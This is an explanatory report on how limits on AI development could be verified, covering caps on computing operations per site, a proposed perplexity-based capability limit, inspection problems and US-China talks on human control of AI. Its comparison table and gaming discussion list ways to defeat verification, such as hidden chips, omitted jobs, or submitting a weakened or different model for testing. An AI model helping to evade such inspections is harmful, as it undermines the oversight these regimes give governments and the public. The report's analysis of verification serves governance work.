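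Outside observers could check a limit on computing speed most easily if it applied to each site. Running 10¹⁹ operations a second would take about 10,000 H100 chips at top speed and roughly ten megawatts of power, which is about the size of the smallest data centre that analysts have reliably recognised from space. But a developer could stay under the limit by splitting the work among several smaller sites or by training for longer.

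Limits on operations also weaken as algorithms improve. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies limit AI's abilities instead, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

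Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new token, gives a probability for every token that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came i-th, and the passage has N tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

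No satellite, power meter or current probe can measure whether a model is over the limit, because two data centres with the same chips and power use could contain models on opposite sides of it. Inspectors would have to run the model themselves, on text that was not in its training data, and confirm that it was the same model the company used. *Mechanisms* describes protected computing environments that might allow such a test without exposing the model, but warns that today's chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

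The measure has problems even with full access. Kaplan, of Anthropic, objected that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparison of three versions of Claude Sonnet supports the first point. An upper limit would be unusually easy to game, because a company would only have to make its model look worse.

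| | Limit on operations | Limit on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors would check | Chips, running time and declared jobs | The finished model |
| Evidence outside the building | Power use and cooling, for large sites | None |
| Link to dangerous ability | Weakens as algorithms improve | Closer, but misses gains from later training |
| Easiest way to cheat | Use hidden chips or leave jobs out | Submit a weakened model, or test a different one |

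Inspectors could use a limit on operations to choose which projects to examine, then use tests of ability to decide whether a project may continue. These tests should go well beyond perplexity. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing, before a developer releases a model widely, whether it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Better sensors would not show whether any such rule would prevent the harm it targets, which they acknowledge is a separate question.

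### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks and had agreed on some general principles. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China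 leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included this.

None of these commitments defines a forbidden act that a sensor could detect or gives either country access to the other's data centres. The new dialogue could still support technical work like that of the Cold War seismologists, who began twenty years before the test-ban treaty. American and Chinese engineers could attach the same type of current probe to a few chips in each country and try to make it give misleading readings.
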